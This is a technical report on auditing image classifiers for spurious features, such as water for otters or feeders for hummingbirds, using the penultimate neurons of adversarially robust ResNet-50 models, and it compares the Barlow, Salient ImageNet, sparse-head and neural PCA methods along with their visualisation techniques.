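# Finding spurious features in image classifiers with the neurons of adversarially robust models

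## What spurious features are and why a robust model is used to find them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "otter" or "lighter". It learns to do this through training, which adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The classifier can learn to use any visual pattern that helps predict the label. Some of these patterns appear with the object but are not part of it, and researchers call them spurious features.

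Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) open *Spuriosity Rankings* with the example of otters. If many of the training photographs of otters contain water, a classifier can learn to treat water as evidence for "otter", and it is then less accurate on the rarer photographs of otters on land. These errors barely lower an ordinary test score, because the test photographs come from the same sources and mostly show otters with water too. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting more photographs would not help, because water would be just as common in the new ones.

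### Core, spurious and harmful

This report uses the definitions from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022). A core feature is a visual pattern that is part of the object a class names, such as fur for an otter. A spurious feature is a pattern that a classifier uses and that often appears with the object but is not part of it. Singla and Feizi first told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. The workers then marked the limbs of a dog as spurious, because a dog with hidden limbs is still a dog, so Singla and Feizi changed the test to whether the feature is part of the object.

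Some features don't fit neatly into the categories of core and spurious. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, which introduced the Barlow method, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that got 31% of purses wrong overall and 42% wrong when a neuron that responds to buckles had a low activation. A buckle is part of the purse, so it counts as a core feature, but many purses have none. They called this an overemphasized feature, and an audit that looks only for spurious features will miss it.

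A classifier can use context without making mistakes. One that gives "otter" a slightly higher score when water is present, for example, may never misclassify an image because of it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore call a spurious feature "harmful" only if it makes a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. Their main example is the hummingbird feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, and several classifiers label a photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird".

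They define this using two sets: C, the images that contain an object of the class, and S, the images that contain the feature. The feature is correlated with the class if some images lie in both sets and some lie in S but outside C. It is spurious if the classifier associates it with that class, and harmful if the feature alone is enough for the classifier to predict the class outside C. Read literally, the condition for correlation is very weak, since one image of a feeder with a hummingbird and one of a feeder without would satisfy it. How often the feature and the class occur together matters most, but the definition leaves that informal.

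A spurious feature can do harm in two ways. A classifier may label an empty feeder "hummingbird", which extends the class to images without a hummingbird but need not lower the test score. It may also label a bee on a feeder "hummingbird", which is plainly an error because "bee" is also a class and the feeder influenced the prediction more than the bee did.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. In the robust model that Wang and colleagues inspected, neuron 595 responds to flowers. This feature is core for "daisy", where the flower is the object, but spurious for "monarch butterfly", where the flower is only what the insect sits on. Water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore". People therefore label class-feature pairs, each consisting of one class and one neuron.

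### How a neuron adds to a class score

A deep classifier passes an image through many layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The last layer before the output is the penultimate layer, and each neuron in it is a neural feature. Its activation measures how strongly the image contains whatever the neuron detects. A final linear layer, the head, then computes one score per class as a weighted sum:

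$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j on image x, w_kj is the weight that connects neuron j to class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how much each neuron contributes to a score by multiplying its activation by its weight. In a made-up example, a flower neuron with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 for "monarch butterfly" adds 0.6 to the butterfly score. The neuron's activation is the same for every class but its weight differs, so one flower neuron can contribute to the scores for both daisies and butterflies.

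### Why people cannot simply list the cues

Most of this work uses ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images and 50 validation images per class. The larger training set helps with cues that appear in a minority of images. A feeder that appears in 15% of hummingbird images gives nearly 200 training examples but only seven or eight validation examples. Singla, Nushi and colleagues ran their failure analysis on the training set because it has more images per class.

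Singla and Feizi describe earlier methods for finding spurious features that relied on human guesses. People proposed candidate cues, annotators labelled images for each cue, and researchers sometimes had to build a new dataset of unusual scenes, such as cows on a beach, to test a guess. This requires too much work for a dataset with 1,000 classes and more than a million images.

People can test only the cues they think to list, which is probably a bigger problem than cost. No one can look through a million images to see which things tend to appear together. Many people would guess water as a cue for otters, but fewer would guess human hands for the rhinoceros beetle, a cue that Wang and colleagues found.

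A trained network can supply the candidate features instead. The neurons in its penultimate layer already detect patterns that help predict the classes, so a person only has to work out what each neuron detects, but this mostly fails with an ordinary network.

### Adversarial training

The remedy came from research on a different problem. Small changes to an image, too slight for people to notice, can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial training defends against such changes by training on them. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, write the objective as

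$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the change to the pixels, and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The inner part searches for the most damaging change whose ℓ2 length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) is at most ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. Engstrom and colleagues approximated the inner search with seven gradient steps per image.

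The robust model whose neurons people inspect, called the reference model, is usually a ResNet-50 with ε = 3 and 2,048 penultimate neurons. For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly across all the values moves each one by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness levels.

Robust models are less accurate than standard ones on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues classified 57.90% of test images correctly, against 76.13% for a standard one. Under adversarial attack, the robust model got 35.16% right and the standard one 0.13%. Few people would deploy the robust model for everyday use, so the model under audit is normally a different, standard network. Singla, Nushi and colleagues say that the robust neurons can then be treated as attributes of the data, not necessarily as part of what the audited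 model computes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical example to show that adversarial training removes a classifier's reliance on weakly correlated inputs. In the example, one input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A standard classifier combines the weak inputs and exceeds 99% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts each weak input slightly can reverse the sign of their average, which drops the classifier's accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong input and scores 95% with or without the attack.

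The strong input in this example need not be part of the object. The water around an otter is a large pattern that tiny pixel changes cannot erase, so adversarial training does little to make a network discard it. A robust model can therefore be used to detect spurious features, and may also rely on them itself.

### Why the neurons of a robust model are legible

Engstrom and colleagues tested legibility by starting with a photograph or random noise and changing its pixels over 200 gradient steps to raise the activation of one neuron in the penultimate layer. With a standard network, the activation rose easily, but the result often looked like the starting image or contained unrecognisable patterns. With a robust network, recognisable patterns such as stripes emerged. The same neuron produced the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs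 that activated the neuron most, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the optimisation.

Researchers had earlier obtained better pictures from standard networks by restricting what the optimised image could look like, but a viewer then cannot tell what in the picture comes from the network and what comes from the restriction. Robust networks produce good pictures without any such restriction.

Tsipras and colleagues had already offered a reason for this. Adversarial training uses image changes that people do not notice. A network that keeps its loss low under all of them must have become insensitive to them, so whatever still affects its output should be something people can see. In a standard network, the quickest way to increase a neuron's activation is to combine thousands of invisible pixel changes, which together look like noise. Adversarial training makes that method ineffective.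 Tsipras and colleagues supported the argument with pictures of gradients, which follow edges in robust networks and look random in standard ones, but they called these experiments "only exploratory".

Early evidence that robust models are aligned with humans was thin. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that such claims rested mostly on looking at visualisations, and that an in-depth study was still missing.

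### Whether the explanation has held

The observation has held up well, but the explanation has held up less well. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends the finding to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients match perceptible structure best at an intermediate level of robustness and less closely at higher levels.

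The invariance argument explains why raising a neuron's activation should change the image visibly, but not why one neuron should stand for one thing. Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy networks that passed 100 features through 20 units, adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so as a proxy, Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features, could reconstruct the activations. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust ResNet-18s, trained at ℓ2 radii up to 5. This result fits their account but does not prove it, and they say that the field has no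 agreed explanation of adversarial examples.

A theoretical result from 2026 on gradient sparsity probably does not apply to the usual reference model. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two-layer networks, a close variant of adversarial training favours gradients concentrated on few pixels when the attack is limited by a cap on the change to each pixel (ℓ∞). This cap acts as a penalty on the sum of absolute gradient values, which pushes many of them to zero. A cap on the ℓ2 length of the change penalises only the gradient's overall length, which does not push values to zero, and ℓ2 training did not increase sparsity in the paper's experiments.

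Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the strongest reason to distrust talk of "human-aligned" models. They started from noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. None of the resulting images was recognisable for a network that withstands 43% of attacks, but a horse, a dog and a deer were recognisable for one that withstands 71%. Even the most robust networks assigned a far wider range of images to a class than people would.

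This is a bigger problem for the general claim than for the audit. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and maximised the scores of whole classes, whereas an audit usually amplifies one neuron in photographs that already activate it strongly. The audit only requires people to be able to name the pattern in such photographs, which researchers can test by asking them.

### The procedure and its history

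With variations, the work proceeds as follows.

1. Researchers take a robust model as the reference model.
2. For each class they rank its neurons by contribution to the class score and keep a few, typically five.
3. They visualise each neuron with the photographs that activate it most, heatmaps of the responsible regions, and feature attacks, which are copies of those photographs altered to exaggerate the pattern.
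4. People judge whether the pattern is part of the object.
5. The neuron's activations then locate the same pattern in many more images without further labelling.
6. Researchers measure how far the model under audit relies on the spurious patterns, and may try to reduce that reliance.

Barlow, posted in December 2020, used robust neurons to describe where a classifier fails. It trained small decision trees to predict errors, so it could miss a spurious feature that the classifier relies on to label images correctly. Wong, Santurkar and Madry also used robust neurons in 2021, but their method could not analyse standard models, as Singla and Feizi point out. *Salient ImageNet*, first posted in October 2021, selected neurons without using the classifier's errors. It covered 232 classes, and workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-feature pairs to be spurious.

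Two papers extended this work to all 1,000 classes in December 2022 and were published at conferences in 2023. Wang and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs and found 630 spurious ones across 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues replaced single neurons with neural PCA components, which are directions along which the weighted activations vary within one class, and looked specifically for harmful features. They kept 322 features across 233 classes. The two totals measure different things because the teams inspected different units, chose them differently and used different criteria for calling one spurious.

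## Choosing which neurons to inspect for each class

The usual reference model has 2,048 penultimate neurons and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes 2,048,000 class-feature pairs. Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers ten cents per judgement and collected five judgements per pair. At that rate, labelling every pair would cost about a million dollars, compared with $2,500 for the 5,000 pairs in the full ImageNet study. Most of the money would go on neurons that barely affect the class. Researchers therefore rank the neurons for each class and show people only the top few, so a spurious feature that is ranked too low is never inspected.

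Research in this area has produced four methods for choosing which neurons to inspect. They rank neurons by whether they predict errors, how much they add to the class score on average, whether a classification head with few weights still uses them, or how much their contribution varies within the class.

### Barlow: neurons that predict errors

Barlow ranks neurons by how well they predict the errors of the model under audit. Singla and colleagues work on one class at a time and group its images in one of two ways. For the class "purse", grouping by label collects every image labelled "purse", which helps explain the purses the classifier missed. Grouping by prediction collects every image the classifier called "purse", which helps explain the other objects it mistook for purses.

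Within a group, let E be 1 if the classifier gets an image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The ranking uses the mutual information between E and the activation of each neuron:

$$I(\phi_j; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \phi_j)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong. Singla and colleagues keep the 20 neurons with the highest values and train a decision tree on them to predict E. A decision tree sorts images into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether neuron 1456 is below 0.3641. The final groups are called leaves. The trees have at most three levels of tests so that people can read them.

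Each leaf has an error rate (ER), the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong, and an error coverage (EC), the share of all the group's errors that fall in the leaf. A leaf counts as a failure mode if its error rate exceeds the base error rate of the whole group by some margin and its coverage exceeds some minimum. In their tests, Singla and colleagues set these thresholds at 10 percentage points and 20%. They score the whole tree by its average leaf error rate:

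$$\text{ALER} = \sum_{l} \text{ER}(l) \times \text{EC}(l)$$

Precision and recall, the usual scores, can miss differences in error rate between a decision tree's leaves, so a new score was needed. The tree predicts an error only in a leaf where the classifier misclassifies more than half the images. If there is no such leaf, precision and recall are both zero, even when one leaf has twice the error rate of another.

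The purse class is a case of this. A standard ResNet-50 got 30.85% of the purse images wrong. A tree with a single test split them on neuron 1456, which responds to buckles. Below an activation of 0.3641, the error rate was 41.79%, and 64.09% of all the errors fell in this leaf. These rates fit a class of 1,300 images with 401 errors, of which 257 fall among the 615 images with little sign of a buckle. That leaves 144 errors among the other 685 images, an error rate of about 0.21. The average leaf error rate is then

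$$0.4179 \times 0.6409 + 0.2102 \times 0.3591 \approx 0.3433$$

which is 0.035 above the base error rate. The split leaves most of the errors unexplained: it removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about whether the classifier gets a purse wrong.

The score also can't fall below the base error rate, because the difference between the two equals the variance of the leaf error rates divided by the base error rate. Even a split on a meaningless neuron shows a slight gain, so the two thresholds are a better guide than the score for deciding whether to inspect a leaf.

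Singla and colleagues checked whether the leaf with the highest product of error rate and coverage in each tree met both thresholds. The table shows the share of the 1,000 classes in which it did.

| Grouping | Levels of tests | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 1 | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| By label | 3 | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| By prediction | 1 | 21.1% | 78.7% |
| By prediction | 3 | 64.9% | 80.4% |

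Single neurons explain the robust model's errors much better than the standard model's, which is unsurprising because the robust model computes its scores from these same neurons. The drop from 97.7% to 89.9% probably occurs because deeper trees divide the errors among smaller leaves, which then have less than 20% coverage.

The tree shows where errors concentrate, but a person still has to decide whether the feature responsible is core or spurious, because the leaves include both kinds. The standard model's error rate on monasteries rose from 39% to 63% when a neuron for greenery, which is not part of a monastery, had a low activation. When the model predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a dog breed, it was wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when a neuron for dog collars had a low activation. But for baseballs, 97% of the errors fell in the leaf with little sign of the stitching,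 which is a core feature.

The weakness in Barlow that Singla and Feizi pointed out follows from the formula. If a classifier gets every image in a group right, even because of a spurious feature, E is always 0, so H(E) is zero and every neuron has zero mutual information with E. Grouping by prediction doesn't necessarily help. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, hummingbird feeders appear in the ImageNet training set only in images of hummingbirds, so treating feeders as hummingbirds causes no training errors for a tree to explain.

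### Salient ImageNet: the largest average contributions

Singla and Feizi dropped errors from the ranking altogether. They take the training images that the robust model assigns to class i, average the activation of each neuron j over them, and multiply by the weight that connects the neuron to the class:

$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = w_{ij} \cdot \frac{1}{|J_i|} \sum_{x \in J_i} \phi_j(x)$$

Here J_i is the set of images that the robust model assigns to class i. IV is the neural feature importance, and people inspect the five neurons with the highest values. Because the model's head is linear, the importances of all 2,048 neurons plus the class constant add up exactly to the average class score. Neuhaus and colleagues report that averaging over the images labelled with the class instead gives the same top five.

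This ranking doesn't use classification errors, so it works even for classes that a model classifies perfectly. It also has to be computed only once, because the activations and weights both come from the reference model. Its drawback is that it uses no information about the model being audited. A high importance means only that the robust model relies on the neuron, whereas Barlow's trees explain the errors of a particular classifier.

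Five neurons per class is an arbitrary cut-off, and the results suggest that it is too low. Across 232 classes, Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at each rank from one to five, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. If that trend continues, many more probably lie just below the cut-off. Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more than five neurons per class. Wang and colleagues kept five when they extended the work to all 1,000 classes, and acknowledge that they did not capture every spurious dependency. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", workers judged all five neurons to be spurious, so the audit of those classes includes no core features.

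The formula has two further limits. First, it treats each class separately, although a prediction depends on the differences between class scores. A neuron that adds 1 to the score of every class will rank high for many of them without changing any prediction. Second, the ranking keeps only the largest positive contributions, so it leaves out neurons with negative weights, whose patterns lower the class's score. If water lowered the score for some land animal, the classifier would do worse on photographs of that animal near water, but the water neuron would be at the bottom of the list.

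### Sparse heads: retraining the last layer to use few neurons

A short list of neurons summarizes a model well only if the model relies mostly on those neurons. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found that an ordinary head relies on too many neurons for this to work. They replaced it with a sparse head, in which most weights are exactly zero, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

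They fit the new head with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. In its simplest form, for predicting a number y from the neuron activations X of N images, it solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0} \; \frac{1}{2N}\,\|X\beta + \beta_0 - y\|_2^2 \; + \; \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

where β holds the weights and β₀ is a constant. For classification, a classification loss replaces the squared error. The penalty on the absolute values of the weights, ‖β‖₁, pushes many of them to exactly zero. The penalty on their squares makes strongly correlated neurons enter the head together. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts.

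Wong and colleagues start with a λ so large that every weight is zero and lower it in 100 steps, which gives a series of heads from empty to dense. They choose the sparsest head whose accuracy on held-out images is within 5% of the best. An accurate ImageNet head needs only about 20 neurons per class. Fitting the whole series for ImageNet takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

Each head was then tested with only its ten largest weights per class, and separately with only the remaining weights, to see how much a short list of neurons captures. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent.

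| Network | Head | All neurons | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Dense | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Sparse | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |

The result for the dense robust head is the most relevant, because audits like Salient ImageNet take their neurons from a similar head. With only its top ten neurons per class, this head keeps less than half of its accuracy, and it is more accurate with only the other 2,038. An audit that inspects five neurons per class therefore probably misses most of what the robust model uses. The comparison isn't exact, because Wong and colleagues ranked neurons by weight alone, and a ranking that also included average activation might pick neurons that preserve more of the accuracy.

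With fewer classes, the top neurons are largely redundant with the rest. On Places-10, which has ten scene types, the dense robust head scored 80.20% with all its neurons, 76.10% with only the top ten and 76.40% without them. Finding only core features among the top ten would therefore not rule out reliance on spurious features in the other neurons.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a robust model's behaviour from a short list of neurons. Participants saw pictures of five neurons with their weights, but not the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the dense one (guessing would give 33.3%). The five neurons were chosen at random from those with substantial weights, so the dense result does not directly measure how informative the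 top five would be.

A sparse head is a different classifier from the original, so an audit of it can miss spurious features that the original uses. Suppose that a feeder neuron and a beak neuron usually respond to the same photographs. The sparse head may use only the beak neuron while the original head uses both, and the audit would then miss the feeder. In another study by Wong and colleagues, annotators judged a smaller share of the patterns to be spurious with the sparse head. This may be because sparse heads rely less on spurious features, or because they leave out some that the original uses.

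Features found through a sparse head sometimes matter to the original model too, though the evidence is clearer for text than for images. Wong and colleagues examined a language model trained to detect toxic comments without relying on mentions of identity groups. They found, using a sparse head, that words referring to these groups now counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases with the sparse head and 62.2% with the original dense head. In images, adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could make the sparse head predict "ballplayer", but the dense head's prediction changed in the same way only in some cases.

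Wong and colleagues fitted sparse heads to a standard ResNet-50 and used it in their annotation study, so Singla and Feizi's objection that this method cannot analyse standard models is too strong. Wong and colleagues did use robust models for the pictures in their main text, because the neurons of standard models are hard to read.

### Neural PCA: directions in which a class varies

Ranking neurons by their mean contribution to the class score can miss features that appear in a minority of images. Suppose that, for a class of bird, one neuron responds to feeders. It adds 2 to the class score in the 15% of images that show a feeder and 0 in the rest, so its mean contribution is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 and its variance is 2² × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.51. Five other neurons respond to parts of the bird, and each adds about 0.5 in every image, with a variance of 0.01. When a feeder is present, its neuron adds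 about four times as much as any of the others, but it ranks sixth by mean contribution, behind all five bird neurons. Ranking by variance instead puts it first by a wide margin.

Neuhaus and colleagues build their method on variance. For each image x and class k, they multiply every activation by its weight for the class, which gives a vector of contributions:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

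The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. They average this vector over the set I_k of training images labelled with the class, to get a mean ψ̄_k, and compute the covariance matrix:

$$C_k = \sum_{x \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)^{T}$$

The matrix records how much each neuron's contribution varies within the class and which contributions rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the contributions vary along them. Each direction is a neural PCA component and can combine many neurons. Covariance usually includes a division by the number of images, which would not change the directions.

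The effect of component l on the class score for an image is

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^{T}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

where v_lj is the entry of v_l for neuron j. The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along the direction. The first is the sum of the direction's entries, which converts that distance into a change in the class score. A direction along which some contributions rise exactly as much as others fall has a sum of zero and does not affect the score. Adding up all the components and the average gives back the score exactly:

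$$f_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j \bar\psi_{kj} + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

If the neurons in the made-up class vary independently, the first component is the feeder neuron. Its α is 2 − 0.30 = 1.7 for an image with a feeder and −0.30 for an image without one. In a real network, several neurons may each respond weakly to feeders. None of them would rank high alone, but PCA can combine them into one component because they vary together.

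There are still 2,048 components per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues narrow them down in two steps before any person looks at them. Variance falls off quickly after the first components, and they keep the 128 with the highest variance. For each of these, they generate an image by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise α. They then keep the ten components whose images the robust model assigns to the class with the highest confidence. The optimisation raises only one component of the score, so high confidence suggests that this component may be enough to trigger the class by itself. If the image also shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder is a good candidate for a harmful spurious feature.

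The confidence step is suited to finding harmful features but poorly suited to other purposes. A spurious feature that raises the class score but cannot trigger the class on its own may not make the top ten, even though the classifier does worse without it.

A cue that appears in nearly every image can also be missed. If a neuron adds 2 to the score in 98% of images, its mean contribution is 1.96 but its variance is only about 0.08, because most of its effect is included in the class average. This problem is less serious in practice. Many ImageNet images labelled "puck" show ice hockey players and a puck too small to see, and Neuhaus and colleagues still found a spurious feature for that class. A common cue probably varies enough in strength between images to appear among the first 128 components.

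Components don't always correspond to single things either. PCA makes its directions perpendicular whether or not the underlying patterns are independent, and it merges patterns that vary together. Neuhaus and colleagues searched a large photo collection using the hummingbird class's feeder component, and many of the images they retrieved showed red flowers. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the component may respond to a feature they share.

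### How the top five neurons missed the feeder

For the hummingbird class, the second component in the robust model that Neuhaus and colleagues used for their main study corresponds to the feeder, and the third corresponds to parts of it. By contrast, the images for the five neurons with the highest average contributions in the robust model of Singla and Feizi were all similar, and the feeder could not be identified as spurious from any of them.

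The difference could have come from the choice of robust model, so Neuhaus and colleagues also computed the components on Singla and Feizi's model. The components again picked out more varied groups of images than the neurons did. The researchers then tested that model on photographs of feeders and red flowers without hummingbirds, and found that it relied on the feature too. Ranking the model's neurons by average contribution had therefore missed a feature that the model used.

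They extended the comparison to all 1,000 classes on Singla and Feizi's model, taking the five training images that most activated each of the top five neurons or components. Different neurons often shared images. The class "badger" had 28 pairs of identical images, and three of its neurons had the same five images. Components overlapped most in the class "lumbermill", which had 10 pairs. The method itself causes some of this difference, since perpendicular directions are bound to overlap less.

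The extra spurious features found with components are better evidence for using them instead of neurons. For "king snake", one component showed human hands, while the five neurons all showed much the same thing and workers labelled them all as core. For "groom", separate components showed the bride, the ceiling lights, and the trees and bushes. These two classes were among the three with the most repeated images across neurons, so they are among the worst cases for choosing neurons. But components also picked out a white fence for "English foxhound", whose neurons had no images in common.

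Neuhaus and colleagues later built a test set from 100 of their neural PCA features, each for a different class. For 46 of those classes, the earlier labelling of the top five neurons had reported no spurious feature. In at least 124 classes, however, only the neurons yielded a spurious feature, though much of that gap comes from the stricter criteria of Neuhaus and colleagues, who wanted only harmful features. Each ranking still misses some features that the other finds, so an audit with time for about fifteen items per class would benefit from using both.

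### New tasks: a linear head on frozen features

All four methods need a network whose neurons people can interpret, and adversarial training is slow and difficult when data is scarce. To avoid repeating it for every new dataset, Wang and colleagues take the robust ResNet-50 that others had trained on ImageNet and freeze everything except the head, the weights that connect neurons to classes. They train a new head for the new classes, which takes minutes, and then rank the neurons by average contribution, as before.

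Wang and colleagues tried this on three datasets. Waterbirds is a benchmark for telling waterbirds from landbirds. In its training images, the background usually matches the type of bird. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task was to tell blond hair from brown. UTKFace contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces, and the tasks were to classify gender and race. Unlike the other two, it was not meant as a test for spurious features.

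| Task | Classes | Accuracy of the new head | Spurious features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 77.6% | Land and water backgrounds |
| CelebA hair colour | 2 | 95.3% | Faces and skin colour |
| UTKFace gender | 2 | 86.5% | Suit and tie for "male", pink for "female" |
| UTKFace race | 5 | 66.7% | Glasses for "Indian" |

On Waterbirds, the method found the spurious feature that the designers had built into the benchmark, which is the background. Some neurons responded only to the background, and the images within a class that activated them least showed the opposite background, such as waterbirds on land. Other neurons responded to core features, including long curved necks. The accuracy of 77.6% is low for a task with two classes, but a head that relies on the background should do badly on the validation images, which were designed to break the link between bird and background.

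The CelebA result was less expected. The known spurious feature in this task is gender, but Wang and colleagues found neurons that focused on faces instead of hair. The people in the images that most activated these neurons appeared to be of one race, and the people in the images that least activated them appeared to be of another. Wang and colleagues concluded that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair and so fail on people with brown skin and blond hair. To their knowledge, no one had reported this bias before. The images support the association, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often such failures occur.

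For UTKFace, they inspected the top 15 neurons per class instead of five and found at least one spurious feature for every class in both tasks. Inspecting more neurons makes finding a spurious feature more likely, so this is weaker evidence of how common such features are than the same result from five neurons would be.

Inspecting a frozen network can reveal only the patterns that its neurons already detect. ImageNet covers enough everyday objects for the neurons to respond to ties, glasses and backgrounds. A cue specific to a specialised dataset, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, might have no neuron that responds to it clearly. The new head also learns to use frozen features, whereas a network trained from scratch on the same data can develop its own. The 66.7% accuracy on race suggests that the frozen features miss much of what matters for that task, and a model trained in full might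 rely on cues that this inspection would not find.

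## Making visible what a neuron responds to

A ranking identifies neurons only by number, so a person has to see what neuron 1456 responds to before judging whether it detects part of a purse. Audits usually show labellers the photographs that activate a neuron most, along with heatmaps and feature attacks. Neuhaus and colleagues replace the feature attacks with an image generated from plain grey.

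### The most activating photographs

Singla and Feizi show five photographs per neuron, taken from the images that the robust model assigns to the class. Singla and colleagues show six. The labeller looks for what the photographs have in common, but they often share several things. In one example from Barlow, it was unclear from the photographs whether the neuron responded to the sky, the water or the ground.

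*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives a similar example. The photographs that most activate a feather neuron would probably show whole birds, so a viewer could also think the neuron detects beaks, claws, greenery or blue sky. Extra photographs help only if some show one candidate without the others. This ambiguity is a particular problem when looking for spurious features, because they tend to appear together with the object.

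### Activation maps

An activation map shows where in the photograph the response comes from. In a ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each neuron, and the neuron's activation is the average of that grid. For a 224 by 224 image the grid has 7 by 7 cells:

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{7}\sum_{q=1}^{7} A_j(p,q)$$

To make the map, researchers rescale the values of the grid A_j to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The heatmap is the same map laid over the photograph in colour, with red for the highest values. In the example with sky, water and ground, the red areas lay on the ground, which showed that the neuron responds to the ground.

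The grid is coarse, with each cell corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging it smooths its edges without adding detail. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside its square, because earlier layers combine information from a wide area. Singla and Feizi show a photograph where the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires. A wire is much thinner than a cell, so the map could hardly have separated the two. They also say that a map overlaps the pattern but may not cover all of it, which matters when researchers later use the maps as masks for adding noise.

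Rescaling sets the strongest cell in every image to 1, which removes information about how strongly the image activates the neuron. A photograph that barely activates the neuron gets a red area, just like one that activates it strongly. This does little harm for the top five images, but the heatmap of a weakly activating image can look more convincing than it should.

A neural PCA component combines many neurons, so it has no single grid. Neuhaus and colleagues visualize such components with GradCAM, which adds up the grids of a convolutional layer, weighting each by how strongly the score depends on it. The result is about as coarse as an activation map.

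### Feature attacks

Even an exact location would not always identify the pattern. Singla and colleagues show a neuron whose heatmaps are red on a monkey's body in one photograph, on the tail in another and on the face in a third. To find out what these have in common, they change the pixels of each photograph x by gradient ascent so that the neuron's activation rises:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \phi_j(x')$$

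Here ρ is the budget, the largest ℓ2 change allowed. The monkeys' limbs and tails became more prominent, so Singla and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to them. That conclusion does not explain why one heatmap was red on the face. In the cougar photograph, the attack amplified the wires, so Singla and Feizi concluded that the neuron responds to them.

The published settings differ considerably:

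| Visualisation | Starting image | What it raises | Step size | Steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attack in Barlow | Photograph | One neuron | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Feature attack in Salient ImageNet | Photograph | One neuron | 40 | 25 | 500 |
| Neural PCA visualisation | Plain grey | One component | Adaptive | 200 | 30 |

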